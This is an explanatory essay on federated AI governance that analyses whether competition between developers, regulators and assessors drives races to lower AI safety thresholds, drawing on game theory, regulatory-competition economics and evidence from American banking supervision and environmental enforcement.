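# Federated AI governance: races to lower safety thresholds, and why records of them do not coordinate competing institutions

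## What are federated governance domains and safety thresholds?

AI governance is the body of laws, company policies and outside tests that limit the risks of building and releasing AI systems. No single institution runs it. Governments pass laws, developers of the most capable ("frontier") models write their own safety frameworks, and outside assessors test models with their own methods. Each institution sets its own limit on acceptable risk, so a model that one considers too risky can be acceptable to another.

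Two models released in April 2026 show how thresholds can differ between developers. Anthropic released Mythos Preview on 7 April and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Testers had both models attempt a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High, the lower of the two risk levels in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and added deployment safeguards and a special access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview triggered no requirements under it, despite completing the attack more often. Anterola, Ball and colleagues point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that Mythos Preview would also have counted as High under OpenAI's definition. Although no threshold required it to, Anthropic did respond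 to the model's cyber skills through Project Glasswing, in which partner organisations used Mythos models to find flaws in their own systems.

Laws differ in the same way. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk when training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, while California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) compares the two figures. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations exceeds the EU threshold but not California's.

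### Domains and federations

A governance domain is the set of activities over which one institution sets and applies its own safety rules. A state's domain covers the activities within its jurisdiction, and a developer's covers its own training runs and releases. OpenAI, for instance, divides its work into research, internal use and public release, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company has held back on safety grounds.

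Assessors are a less obvious case. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the non-profit METR all test other people's models, and their rules for evidence cover which tests to run and which results should cause concern. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that two assessors can reach different verdicts on one model if they classify risks differently or use different benchmarks or red-team tasks (staged attempts to provoke harmful behaviour).

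A federation is an arrangement in which several domains keep their own rules but recognise one another, share infrastructure or serve the same market. This definition is deliberately loose. It includes frontier developers because they sell to the same customers, even though they never signed a formal agreement to federate.

AI agents, programs that plan and act over many steps with little supervision, have created a newer kind of domain. When several organisations put agents into one marketplace or codebase, each governs its own agents and none governs the whole system. A study for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), calls this federated governance. The study places it between singular governance, where one organisation controls every agent, and open environments, where agents interact with unfamiliar agents without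 common rules.

The federated tier that Reid and colleagues describe has two layers. The agreement layer covers what participants contract to do, including how they configure agents, who bears liability and how they settle disputes. The infrastructure layer handles messages, identity checks and monitoring. The participants may write the framework together, or a mediator such as a marketplace owner may impose it. Their interests may coincide, as when 13 banks worked together on fraud detection in a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, or conflict, as when rival sellers' pricing agents compete on one site. Reid and colleagues compare the arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries work within the framework of the International Civil Aviation Organization. They count any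 unit of authority as an "organisation", even a team inside a firm, so their account also fits states and developers. However, the aviation comparison makes AI governance look more coordinated than it is, because frontier developers compete in the same market without any such shared framework.

### Why federate at all

The alternative is one authority with one rulebook, and there are decent reasons not to want it.

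Local knowledge is the most practical reason for federated governance. India has left AI rules largely to ministries and sector regulators, who already know their industries. Agarwal and Nene (2026), in *A Federated Architecture for Sector-Led AI Governance*, propose that each sector collect its own incident data under a common national standard, so that analysts can compare sectors without centralising control. They acknowledge that the sector-led model fragments policy and leaves some incidents unreported in fields like power and telecommunications.

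*From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that overlapping jurisdictions find out sooner what works locally by trying different rules, and that scattered veto points make the whole system harder to capture. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) adds that having several centres of authority provides redundancy, because the others can cover for one that fails. These arguments are theoretical, but the April case lends some support to the one about redundancy. The UK institute tested Mythos Preview independently, so evidence of the model's cyber capability did not depend on whether its developer's framework covered that capability.

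Members of a federation can also leave a bad authority. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) simulates communities of language-model agents that delegate power to "centres", and whenever governance can change hands, the members a centre has exploited leave it first. Unfortunately, the freedom to leave disciplines strict centres just as well as abusive ones. Developers use the same freedom when they pick the regulator, certifier or evaluator most likely to approve their product, a practice known as assessor shopping.

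A single global rulebook may not be possible. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that strategic rivalry makes states reluctant to share assessments or thresholds, and that they should aim in the meantime for interoperability, which is less demanding than full harmonisation. A middle course is a common floor, a minimum standard that every domain must meet but may exceed. Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber floor that a model crosses if it completes the network attack once within a set computing budget, as both April models would have done.

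### The parts of a threshold

A safety threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a domain requires safeguards, a halt or a report. It specifies what is measured, the level that triggers action and the action required. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes passages from the framework of G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. G42 measures capability in biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. Once a model reaches the threshold, the company must meet the second level on each of its scales for deployment and security mitigations. It must restrict the model's release if it cannot meet the deployment level, and pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot meet the security level.

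OpenAI followed the same sequence in 2026. In August it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. After more tests, it designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the stronger safeguards that followed. By then the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the 2025 text is not settled.

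What a domain chooses to measure matters more than it may seem. OpenAI's cyber trigger depends on what a model can do, Google DeepMind's on the additional harm to expect from it. Anterola and colleagues write expected harm for one route of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. They then scale the AI-enabled harm by a factor for release conditions, set at 1 for public access and below 1 where the developer vets its users. A capable model behind strict vetting can therefore cross a capability trigger while its expected harm stays under an outcome trigger. Neither company need be cheating for the two to reach opposite verdicts.

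Loosening is any change that lets more risk through, and a domain can loosen one part of a threshold, such as how risk is measured, without changing the others. Many frameworks compare a new model with existing AI rather than with what people can do without AI, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that this can gradually normalise intolerable risk. Suppose the limit is a rise of five percentage points in an attacker's chance of success, and each generation of models adds three. No generation crosses the limit when compared with its predecessor, but the second crosses it when compared with an attacker without AI, because the total rise is six points.

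An institution can weaken a threshold by moving the trigger or by reducing the required action. A moved trigger is easier to spot. If the EU adopted California's compute figure, the model with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall below the threshold, even though every duty in the Act stayed the same. Anthropic reduced a required action in May 2025, when it widened the class of insiders that its security standard need not guard against, according to its log of policy versions (Anthropic, 2026). Models that crossed the threshold still needed that standard, but it covered fewer attackers.

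Finally, a domain can leave the text in place but not enforce it, by granting waivers, skipping tests or accepting weak evidence. This is the hardest form for outsiders to see because the text doesn't change. The same log includes a mild example of a missed rule, Anthropic's 2024 disclosure that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing.

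### When loosening is a race

In a race, domains loosen their safety thresholds one after another, each because another has loosened or because it expects another to. The test is whether a domain would have loosened its threshold even if its rivals had not and it had not expected them to.

Much of what looks like a race is not one. The European and Californian compute triggers differ tenfold, but a lasting gap does not show that either side has changed its threshold. Such differences can be harmless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that coordination does not require identical regulation everywhere, though it does require attention to the gaps that cross-border activity creates. Standards can also drift independently of competitors. Anthropic moved from three months to six after missing its own deadline, and a baseline of comparison can slip without any rival.

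Relaxation on new evidence is harder to classify. In October 2026 Anthropic widened a programme that gives vetted security professionals access to its models with fewer automated blocks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports results from ten multistage attack challenges, with five attempts at each. The ordinary safeguards stopped Claude Opus 5.5 at the first prompt in all 50 attempts. With the access meant for authorised attack testing, the safeguards stopped none, and the model completed 34. Anthropic presents the change as help for defenders, who had already found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities with Mythos models, and it checks applicants and retains data to watch for misuse. Those conditions make the stated reason believable, but they do not settle whether Anthropic was responding to a competitor, since a company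 doing so would probably offer a safety reason too.

The timing of threshold changes is limited evidence of whether domains are racing to lower them. Two domains may lower their thresholds in the same month because both have read the same study, and a domain that fears being undercut may move first. A domain may also have both a good reason and a competitive one, either of which would have been enough.

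### Externality, dominant choice and equilibrium

Game theory has standard terms for explaining why an institution that prefers strict thresholds would join a race to lower them, and a simple example from Reid and colleagues illustrates them. A company gives a group of agents a fixed daily pool of credits for an online service. Each agent finishes its task faster by drawing on the pool freely.

Suppose ten agents share a pool of credits. An agent that spends a credit gets all of the benefit but bears only about a tenth of the cost, because the other nine lose the use of that credit too. The cost that falls on the others is called an externality. If the other nine hold back, the pool will last anyway, and the tenth agent loses almost nothing by drawing freely. If they draw freely, the pool will run out whatever the tenth does, and holding back only means it gets less done before then. Drawing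 freely is therefore the dominant choice, the one that serves an agent best whatever the others do. When every agent draws freely, the outcome is an equilibrium, because none can do better by changing course alone. It is a bad outcome, since the credits run out early and every task stalls, including those of agents that use few credits.

Simulation evidence also supports this theoretical result. Reid and colleagues cite GovSim, in which language models shared a fishery or a pasture and in most rounds quickly exhausted it, although a sustainable strategy was available. They conclude that organisations that configure their agents to hold back lose out to those that do not. They also cite older research that found people can sustain common resources where there is monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated sanctions.

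Safety thresholds have some of the same structure. A domain that keeps a strict threshold faces delays and loses business, while much of the safety benefit goes to everyone else. Anthropic's policy includes the concern that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though Anthropic says this has not yet happened.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) puts AI governance in one class with several other coordination failures, including athletes who play without helmets and depositors who start a bank run. Going without a helmet is a dominant choice because it gives a player a slight edge whatever the others wear. A depositor, by contrast, has no reason to withdraw as long as everyone else keeps their money in the bank. The bank therefore has two equilibria, calm and panic, and a credible assurance about what others will do can be enough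 to keep the calm one. It is not obvious which of these two cases AI safety thresholds resemble, and the answer may vary from one pair of domains to another.

Sharing information is enough when ignorance is the whole problem. Reid and colleagues describe agents from two firms that exchange a field labelled "deadline" and attach different meanings to it. If both firms want the delivery to arrive on time, a shared definition removes the fault. But if all ten agents drawing on the pool of credits could see each other's consumption, drawing freely would still be the best choice for each. The pool could even empty sooner, because agents that see others over-extracting may extract more themselves.

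## How can competition between domains lower everyone's threshold?

Competition can push every domain to adopt a lower threshold that none of them wanted. In an imaginary example, domains A, B and C all start with strict thresholds, and each hosts activity worth 30 to it, such as jobs and taxes for a state, sales for a developer or fees for an assessor. A domain that loosens its threshold draws activity worth 15 from each rival that is still strict, because business goes where approval is quicker or cheaper. Each loosening also causes harm of 36, 12 to each domain, regardless of which one loosened.

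If A alone loosens, it hosts 60 units of activity and bears 12 of harm, so it nets 48. B and C each keep 15 units of activity and bear 12 of harm, so they net 3. If B also loosens, C loses its remaining activity. A and B then host 45 each and bear 24 of harm, so they net 21, while C nets -24. Once C loosens too, no strict domain is left to draw activity from, and each domain hosts 30 again. But each bears 36 of harm, so each nets -6.

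| Domains that have loosened | Each loose domain gets | Each strict domain gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30 | 90 |
| One | 48 | 3 | 54 |
| Two | 21 | -24 | 18 |
| All three | -6 | – | -18 |

A domain gains 18 by loosening its threshold, whatever its rivals do. If both rivals are strict, loosening takes it from 30 to 48. If one is loose, it goes from 3 to 21, and if both are loose, from -24 to -6. Loosening brings the domain 30 in activity, which it either takes from strict rivals or stops loose ones from taking, but also 12 in harm. Loosening is therefore the dominant choice, even for a domain that deplores the race, so all three loosen and each ends up 36 worse off than at the start.

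A domain that bore the full 36 of the harm it caused would not loosen, since it would pay 36 to win 30. More generally, if each loosening causes harm H, the gain from loosening is

30 − H/3 when all three share the harm, and 30 − H when the loosening domain bears it all.

The race can therefore run for any H below 90 when the harm is shared, but only for H below 30 when each domain bears all the harm it causes. Spillovers make a race much easier to start, but one can start without them. If each loosening caused harm of 24, all of it to the domain that loosened, that domain would still gain 6 by loosening, and once all three had loosened, each would fall from 30 to 6.

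The example assumes that looser thresholds only move activity between domains and never increase the total, so it takes for granted that the strict thresholds were worth having. If looser thresholds also allowed valuable products that the strict ones had blocked, everyone might gain from the race. Much of the academic argument about regulatory competition depends on whether looser rules bring such gains.

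### How activity moves

The textbook mechanism is relocation, in which a firm moves because moving costs less than it will save on compliance. For instance, an AI developer could train its next model in another country. But moving does not exempt a firm from rules that apply where its product is sold. The EU's AI Act covers models placed on the EU market wherever the developer is based.

A developer can respond to a rule like that by withholding the product. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, mentions a parallel in American accident law: manufacturers may pull a product from a market if juries there make large awards. They can do this without moving a factory. Customers in the stricter domain lose the product, and their complaints put pressure on the domain to loosen its rules. The threat of withdrawal may be enough. Outsiders will also struggle to tell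 whether rules delayed a launch or the developer would have delayed it anyway.

Under mutual recognition, a product approved in one domain can enter the others, which saves repeating the same tests. National regulators of clinical trials already recognise one another's findings under formal arrangements, as Vishwarupe and colleagues point out. But if approval in any one of A, B and C is enough for all three, a developer needs to satisfy only the loosest. A strict domain can then keep its written threshold unchanged and still lose the protection, because its residents can receive products approved under another domain's looser one.

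Assessor shopping is similar, except that the developer chooses an examiner instead of a place. The most concrete AI example is a proposal by Vishwarupe and colleagues that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, demand checkable evidence for the safety claims in its papers. Some of that evidence is too dangerous to publish, so a federation of secure hosts would review it in confidence. The hosts would include national AI safety institutes, METR and university laboratories.

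The proposal names three ways in which the federation could fail, each with a remedy:

- Hosts could apply different standards of adequacy. A conference panel would audit a sample of their verdicts and publish how well they agree.
- Authors could shop for the most lenient host. The conference's senior programme committee would therefore assign the host, by subject expertise.
- The federation could shrink to one host, which would amount to centralisation. A review in the third year would either recruit more hosts or scale the scheme back.

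The remedy for shopping seems right because it takes the choice of host away from the party that benefits from leniency. But authors could still petition for another host within seven days, on grounds such as a conflict of interest or a legal bar on sending data abroad. The committee would have to stop them from using these petitions to shop for a more lenient host.

Commercial certification is harder to protect, because the developer normally picks the certifier. Ball (2025) proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers who opted in would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of verifying compliance, and the plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Those safeguards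 will need to be strong, because if two certificates bring the same legal protection, a developer has good reason to choose the easier one.

Finally, domains can imitate one another before any activity moves. The legal scholar Kirsten Engel surveyed American state environmental regulators. Nearly a third said their state had altered a standard when another state's was less stringent, and somewhat fewer said the same about a more stringent one. Revesz (1997), in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, quotes these figures but doubts that they prove much, since sellers in a healthy market also adjust their prices after a competitor does. The answers show that regulators watch each other, but not whether they feared losing industry or thought another state had a better rule.

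### The case that competition works

Many economists expect competition between governments to do good. The classic source is *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956). Governments need to know how much people want public services, but people understate their wishes because admitting to them may raise their taxes. Tiebout argues that people reveal their wishes when they choose a town. Suppose lifeguards win higher wages and taxes rise in towns with beaches. Residents who don't care about beaches will leave if the tax saving is worth the cost of moving, and the country ends up with fewer lifeguards. By the same logic, safety thresholds should differ, so that cautious people can live under strict ones and others can accept more risk.

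Tiebout's conditions are demanding. People must move freely, know what every town offers and have many towns to choose from, and their jobs must not limit where they live. Each town must have an ideal size and try to reach it. No town's services may help or harm its neighbours, the condition that A, B and C break. Tiebout acknowledged that a town benefits when its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease and suffers when its neighbour's policing is poor. Where such effects are large, he wrote, some form of integration may be justified.

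Later theorists found the result fragile even in the setting it was meant for. In *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, Bewley (1981) proves a rigorous version, but only under special assumptions that make local public goods essentially private. He then uses a series of examples to show that more general versions may have no equilibrium, or an inefficient one.

The more relevant model for safety thresholds concerns mobile industry. In *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988), Oates and Schwab analysed places that compete for capital by setting a tax on it and a standard for local environmental quality. More capital raises wages, but attracting it means lower taxes or dirtier air. When the workers in each place are alike, every place chooses a net tax of zero, so firms pay only for the public services they use. Each place then tightens its standard until the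 last improvement in air quality is worth exactly the wages residents give up for it. These choices are also best for society as a whole.

This result depends heavily on the zero tax. If a firm pays only for what it uses, its departure doesn't leave a gap in the budget. But when places tax capital above that level, they gain revenue when a firm arrives and lose it when one leaves. Each place can then capture a neighbour's tax base by lowering its standard, so standards end up too lax. A, B and C are in this situation, since the 15 that one domain gains is 15 that another loses.

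In *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, Oates (2001) later called such models restrictive, because they assume that places are too small to affect the national capital market, have a full set of taxes and do not act strategically towards their neighbours. When theorists relax those assumptions, the models typically produce standards that are too lax. Oates still considers the theory inconclusive, because in other models competition makes local choices more efficient. There is also little evidence of how large the distortions are, and a race that does very little harm may not justify a uniform national rule that fits few places well.

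### Revesz and the critics

The law professor Richard Revesz applied this economics to American environmental law in 1992, when the usual defence of federal minimum standards was that states would otherwise undercut each other. The 1997 article restates the argument that states competing for industry are selling a good, the right to locate there, and that competition between sellers is normally welcome. Oates and Schwab's model supports that view.

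Revesz concedes that states sometimes act strategically with bad results, but argues that the resulting standards can be too strict as easily as too lax. A firm with market power can get a state to set a lax standard, but a state with market power can impose one that is too strict. Overly strict standards would call for a federal ceiling, rather than the floor that race-to-the-bottom arguments usually defend. A minimum federal standard for pollution control may also just shift the competition to other areas, such as worker safety or tax breaks.

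Swire's reply treats whether competition makes rules laxer and whether laxer rules are worse as separate questions, though the phrase "race to the bottom" combines them. Swire and Revesz both expect laxer rules in most cases, but they disagree about whether that is bad. In the traditional story, two identical states start at the best level of strictness, say seven out of ten. One lowers its standard to attract factories, the other follows, and both end up at four with as many factories as before and dirtier air. Swire thinks something like this often happens, because the reassuring models leave out three common problems: pollution crosses borders, officials can't measure costs and benefits accurately, and they don't always serve their residents.

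The measurement problem matters a good deal for AI, where activity is easier to count than risk. If A's officials put their share of the harm at 4 when it is really 12, they will expect a net gain of 26 from loosening. Revesz answers that mistakes can also help. If officials believed that each loosening caused harm of 100, they would expect to bear about 33 of it, more than the 30 they could win, and would stay strict. So whether uncertainty makes a race more likely depends on whether officials underestimate or overestimate the harm.

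Engel replied with evidence from the same survey that a substantial minority of states relaxed environmental standards to attract firms, and from other studies that such standards have little influence on where firms locate. If so, states give up clean air for almost nothing. Revesz objects that a small influence is not zero, that the survey did not ask about firms expanding where they already were, and that the original standards may have been too strict. These objections are fair, but they show only that the harm is unproven. Engel's finding also suggests that domains could race because of a mistaken belief, a possibility the three-domain example leaves out. If loosening really drew 2 from each rival instead of 15, a domain that loosened would gain 4 and lose 12, so no well-informed domain would do it, but domains that wrongly expected 15 still would.

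Another critic, Daniel Esty, disputed the claim that a federal floor merely shifts competition to other areas. Esty argued that states should compete over things whose downsides are clearer, because environmental harm is hard to assess and sometimes irreversible. Revesz replied that irreversibility is a reason for caution at every level of government, not for central control. Esty's argument seems stronger for AI, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, whereas a state can repeal a tax break.

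The two sides disagree less about spillovers. Revesz accepts that pollution crossing state lines is a compelling reason for federal rules where the states are unlikely to reach an agreement themselves. When A, B or C loosens its threshold, two-thirds of the resulting harm falls outside the domain that caused it, so even Revesz, the best-known sceptic of the race argument, would have grounds to support a common rule for them. He would want that rule to cover only the harm that crosses borders and let each domain decide everything else.

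### Which premises AI meets

The premise that activity can move between domains fits some parts of AI better than others. A developer's customers can send the same request to a competitor's model within minutes, and an assessor's clients can change assessors between one model and the next. States keep activity more easily because data centres and research staff are slow to move, although a developer can withhold a product from a country without moving anything.

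The case for cross-border harm is stronger, though it depends on the risk. Oates distinguishes three kinds of pollution by what determines environmental quality Q in place i:

- Q_i = f(E), where only total emissions E matter, as with greenhouse gases
- Q_i = g(e_i), where only the place's own emissions e_i matter, as with local drinking water
- Q_i = h(e_1, e_2, ..., e_n), where the pattern of emissions across all n places matters, as with acid rain

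Cyberattacks resemble the greenhouse case, because an attacker can use a model released in one country against victims in any other. A faulty system for assessing benefit claims in one city is more like drinking water, and under Oates's framework, the city would set that threshold. Most people who talk about an "AI race" ignore this difference. A domain that loosens its rules for the benefits system may be making a mistake, but it does little harm to its neighbours.

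Rules can also increase spillovers. The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited pollution in the surrounding air, which gave states a reason to encourage taller chimneys that carried smoke into other states. Revesz reports that the United States had two chimneys above 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. An AI threshold that counted only harm to a domain's own residents would similarly tempt the domain to restrict risky services at home while still selling them abroad.

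It is less certain that domains compete over thresholds. Developers can, because safeguards delay releases and block requests that paying customers want to make. States can also attract companies with cheap electricity, subsidies and skilled workers, and the studies of factory location suggest that safety rules may matter much less to companies than other factors. Revesz's point about displacement applies here too. If all three domains agreed on a common trigger for cyber capability, they could still compete through waivers or lenient enforcement.

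The remaining premise, that no market is dominant, probably fails for AI. A frontier developer would be reluctant to abandon either the United States or the EU. Suppose A is such a market, so looser rivals can draw no activity from it. B and C can still take 15 from each other, and each gains 3 by loosening, so both loosen. Every domain then gets 6, which is 30 of activity less 24 of harm. If A loosened too, it would regain no activity, because it had lost none, and it would drop to -6, so A stays strict. Every domain does better than the -6 it would get if all three loosened, but A still suffers harm from B and C.

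Developers have market power as well. Ball notes that only a small number of firms build frontier systems, and a state that one of them refuses has few alternatives. By Revesz's reasoning, powerful firms push standards down and powerful states push them up, so the net effect depends on whether the state or the firm needs the other more.

### When competition raises standards

A large market can resist a race to lower standards, and it can also pull standards up elsewhere. The political scientist David Vogel described this effect, with California's car-emissions rules as the main example. Swire explains that exporters have to meet the strict rule to sell in the large market, and once they have paid to comply, they no longer mind the same rule at home. Their success also shows that the rule is affordable, which takes away the usual argument against it.

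Swire points out that this works for products but hardly at all for processes. California can inspect the cars sold there, but it cannot easily control emissions from a factory in Nevada. The same distinction applies to AI thresholds. Regulators in a large market can test how a model responds to dangerous requests before allowing it on sale. They have much more trouble checking how well a foreign developer guards its model weights, or what it does with a model it uses only internally. Customers can also avoid product rules if they can buy across the border, and they can reach an AI service in another country without leaving home.

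Customers may also prefer the strict domain. If activity flowed towards strict thresholds at the same rate of 15, a domain that loosened alone would lose 30 of activity and bear 12 of harm, so no domain would loosen alone. A customer who wants help with a cyberattack will prefer a lax domain, but banks and hospitals might well prefer a strict one, provided they can tell a strict threshold from a lax one that only sounds strict.

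Some evidence suggests that stricter American states lead their neighbours to become stricter too. Oates describes a study by Fredriksson and Millimet of spending on pollution control between 1977 and 1994. States spent more when their neighbours were strict, while lax neighbours had no apparent effect. However, spending is an imperfect measure of standards, and most of those states were competing for factories under federal minimum standards, which AI developers do not have.

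Upward pressure is not always good either. Residents who fight any new facility near their homes can block projects that would do more good than harm, which Swire treats as the race to the bottom in reverse. Companies also support strict rules that their competitors will find harder to meet. An AI developer with a large testing department might favour an expensive testing requirement for that reason, though the requirement could still prevent enough harm to justify the expense.

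## Has competition between regulators lowered standards in other fields?

Theory alone does not settle whether competition between regulators lowers standards. The best evidence comes from fields older than AI, where several authorities have applied the same or similar rules for decades.

### One bank, two supervisors

American banking offers the clearest comparison of two authorities applying the same rules. Banks can choose a national or a state charter. A state-chartered bank answers to both its state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Both supervisors rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on a scale called CAMELS, after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A rating of 3 or higher indicates at least moderate concern. A worse rating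 can raise a bank's insurance premium and keep it from getting approval for a merger.

Comparing banks under different supervisors would prove little, because banks choose their charters. If one supervisor's banks had better ratings, the supervisor might be lenient, or sound banks might prefer it. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using a rotation of examiners. Since the Riegle Act of 1994, state and federal examiners have alternated at most state-chartered banks, every 12 months or, at smaller banks, every 18. Congress wanted to spare banks two examinations in the same year, but the rotation also means that a fixed schedule determines who examines a bank, regardless of the bank's condition.

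The researchers could therefore compare each bank with itself. In simplified form, their model of bank i's rating in quarter t is

rating_it = a_i + q_t + θ × federal_it + e_it

where a_i stands for everything constant about the bank, q_t for whatever affects all banks in that quarter, such as a recession, and e_it for the remaining noise. The term federal_it is 1 if a federal agency led the latest examination and 0 if the state did, so θ is the average difference in strictness. Suppose a bank's ratings go 2, 1, 2, 1 as the examiners alternate. Its health might really have changed once or twice, but that can't explain why so many banks' ratings follow the rota.

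The gap between federal and state ratings was large. Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest for management, the component that depends most on the examiner's judgement. After federal examinations, banks also reported more overdue loans, held more capital and made lower profits, although their lending grew at the same pace. Some banks began adjusting their books two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, so the true gap may be larger than measured.

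Leniency seems to have done harm. The gap was about 40% wider in states whose bank-failure rate was one standard deviation higher. For individual banks, a past gap one standard deviation wider made a later rating of 4 or 5 about 40% more likely. Lenient examiners may have delayed needed repairs. However, Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a causal reading requires assumptions about why the gap differs between states, and that the ideal number of troubled banks is not zero. In the abstract of their 2013 draft, they wrote that inconsistency makes regulation less effective, but in the study published in 2014 they wrote only that it "may". The rotation also leaves out the largest banks and any bank whose last rating was worse than 2.

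State examiners seem to have been softer because they were protecting local jobs or missing problems, rather than racing to match laxer states. The strongest explanation the researchers found was the local economy. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap was around 50% wider. States that spent less on training examiners were also softer. The researchers found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them, since states whose examiners more often left for jobs in finance were stricter. The closest evidence of competition is that states with softer examiners gained more new banks. Domain A gets the same reward for loosening in the three-domain example, but this doesn't show that any state loosened its standards to attract banks.

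Agarwal and colleagues also tested the effect of introducing the rotation. Federal examiners had previously visited every year alongside state examiners, but under the rotation they led only every other examination. The study compared the affected banks with similar national banks and savings banks whose supervision had not changed, over the eight quarters before and after the rotation began. Ratings at the affected banks became milder, and the banks held slightly less capital. Oversight can evidently soften without competition when a strict authority accepts a lenient one's examination in place of its own.

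### Countrywide picks its regulator

Banks can also leave a supervisor altogether. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised the national bank owned by Countrywide Financial, a large mortgage lender, and the Federal Reserve supervised the parent company. Countrywide decided to turn the bank into a thrift, a savings institution that specialises in property lending, under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* put the assets involved at $88.9 billion and described the switch as a win for the OTS and a loss for the other two agencies. The OTS announced its approval on 5 March 2007 in *OTS Approves Countrywide Application*. The bank would keep its premises and main business, so little changed apart from the supervisor.

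Countrywide said it was converting to a thrift because it could grow better with a single primary regulator, according to National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Plans Thrift Conversion*. The official inquiry into the financial crisis later gave another reason, as summarised by Agarwal and colleagues: the OCC had begun to look harder at Countrywide's property appraisals, and the Federal Reserve disliked its option ARMs, adjustable-rate mortgages that let borrowers choose how much to pay each month. HousingWire also reported that the OTS required less capital in reserve. Both reasons may be true, since moving to the OTS gave Countrywide a single regulator that was also more lenient.

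The OTS had a reason to accommodate the institutions it supervised, because their fees funded it. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Neglect and Inaction* argues that the OTS and the OCC came to see banks as customers, and hesitated to do anything that might drive one to another regulator. The Center is an advocacy group that wanted a new consumer agency, but Senate investigators found some support for its view. Their report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, quotes a May 2007 email in which the OTS director, John Reich, called the thrift Washington Mutual "my largest constituent". Reich testified that the word was a habit from working in Congress. Washington Mutual's collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history, and the Senate inquiry blamed it largely on delayed action while the OTS and the FDIC were at odds.

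The Treasury proposed merging the OTS, a lenient regulator, into the OCC. The Center for Responsible Lending's *The Second S&L Scandal* supported the plan, and the merger took place in October 2011. Banks could still look for another lenient regulator, and a large number of small banks reportedly moved from federal to state charters afterwards.

Countrywide's move is a clear case of assessor shopping, but weaker evidence of a race. In a race, the OCC or the Federal Reserve would have loosened their standards because the OTS was winning business. Countrywide seems to have left because those two agencies were getting stricter. Losing such a large client could have made both more cautious about upsetting other large clients, but the move alone doesn't show that this happened.

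### Do states follow lax neighbours or strict ones?

Studies of environmental enforcement come closer to testing for a race, because they track how American states respond to one another over time. The federal government sets the main pollution standards and leaves most inspections and penalties to the states. A state that wants to attract industry can therefore enforce the standards less strictly without changing any written rules.

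Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, examined how states enforced federal laws on air, water and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. The standard model in this research, which Konisky (2007), in *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, sets out, is

E_it = δ Σ_j w_ijt E_jt + βX_it + s_i + y_t + ε_it

Here E_it is state i's enforcement in year t, measured as either inspections or enforcement actions, such as penalties, per regulated facility. The sum is the weighted average enforcement of the states it competes with, where w is the weight given to each. X_it covers other influences, such as income and unemployment, s_i covers whatever stays constant about the state, y_t covers whatever affects all states that year, and ε_it is noise. The coefficient of interest, δ, measures how far a state's enforcement follows that of its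 rivals.

δ is hard to estimate because when two states watch each other, a simple comparison can't separate the first state's influence on the second from the second's influence on the first. Konisky therefore predicted the rivals' enforcement from their income, population, density and urbanisation, and used the prediction in place of the real figure. This works if those characteristics affect a state only through its rivals' enforcement. That is plausible but not certain, since a rich neighbour might influence a state in other ways.

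*Environmental Federalism* (Millimet, 2014), a survey of this research, reports that when rival states' enforcement changed by 10%, a state changed its own by 5 to 15% in the same direction. But in a race to the bottom, states would copy lax rivals and ignore strict ones, and Konisky found that they copied both.

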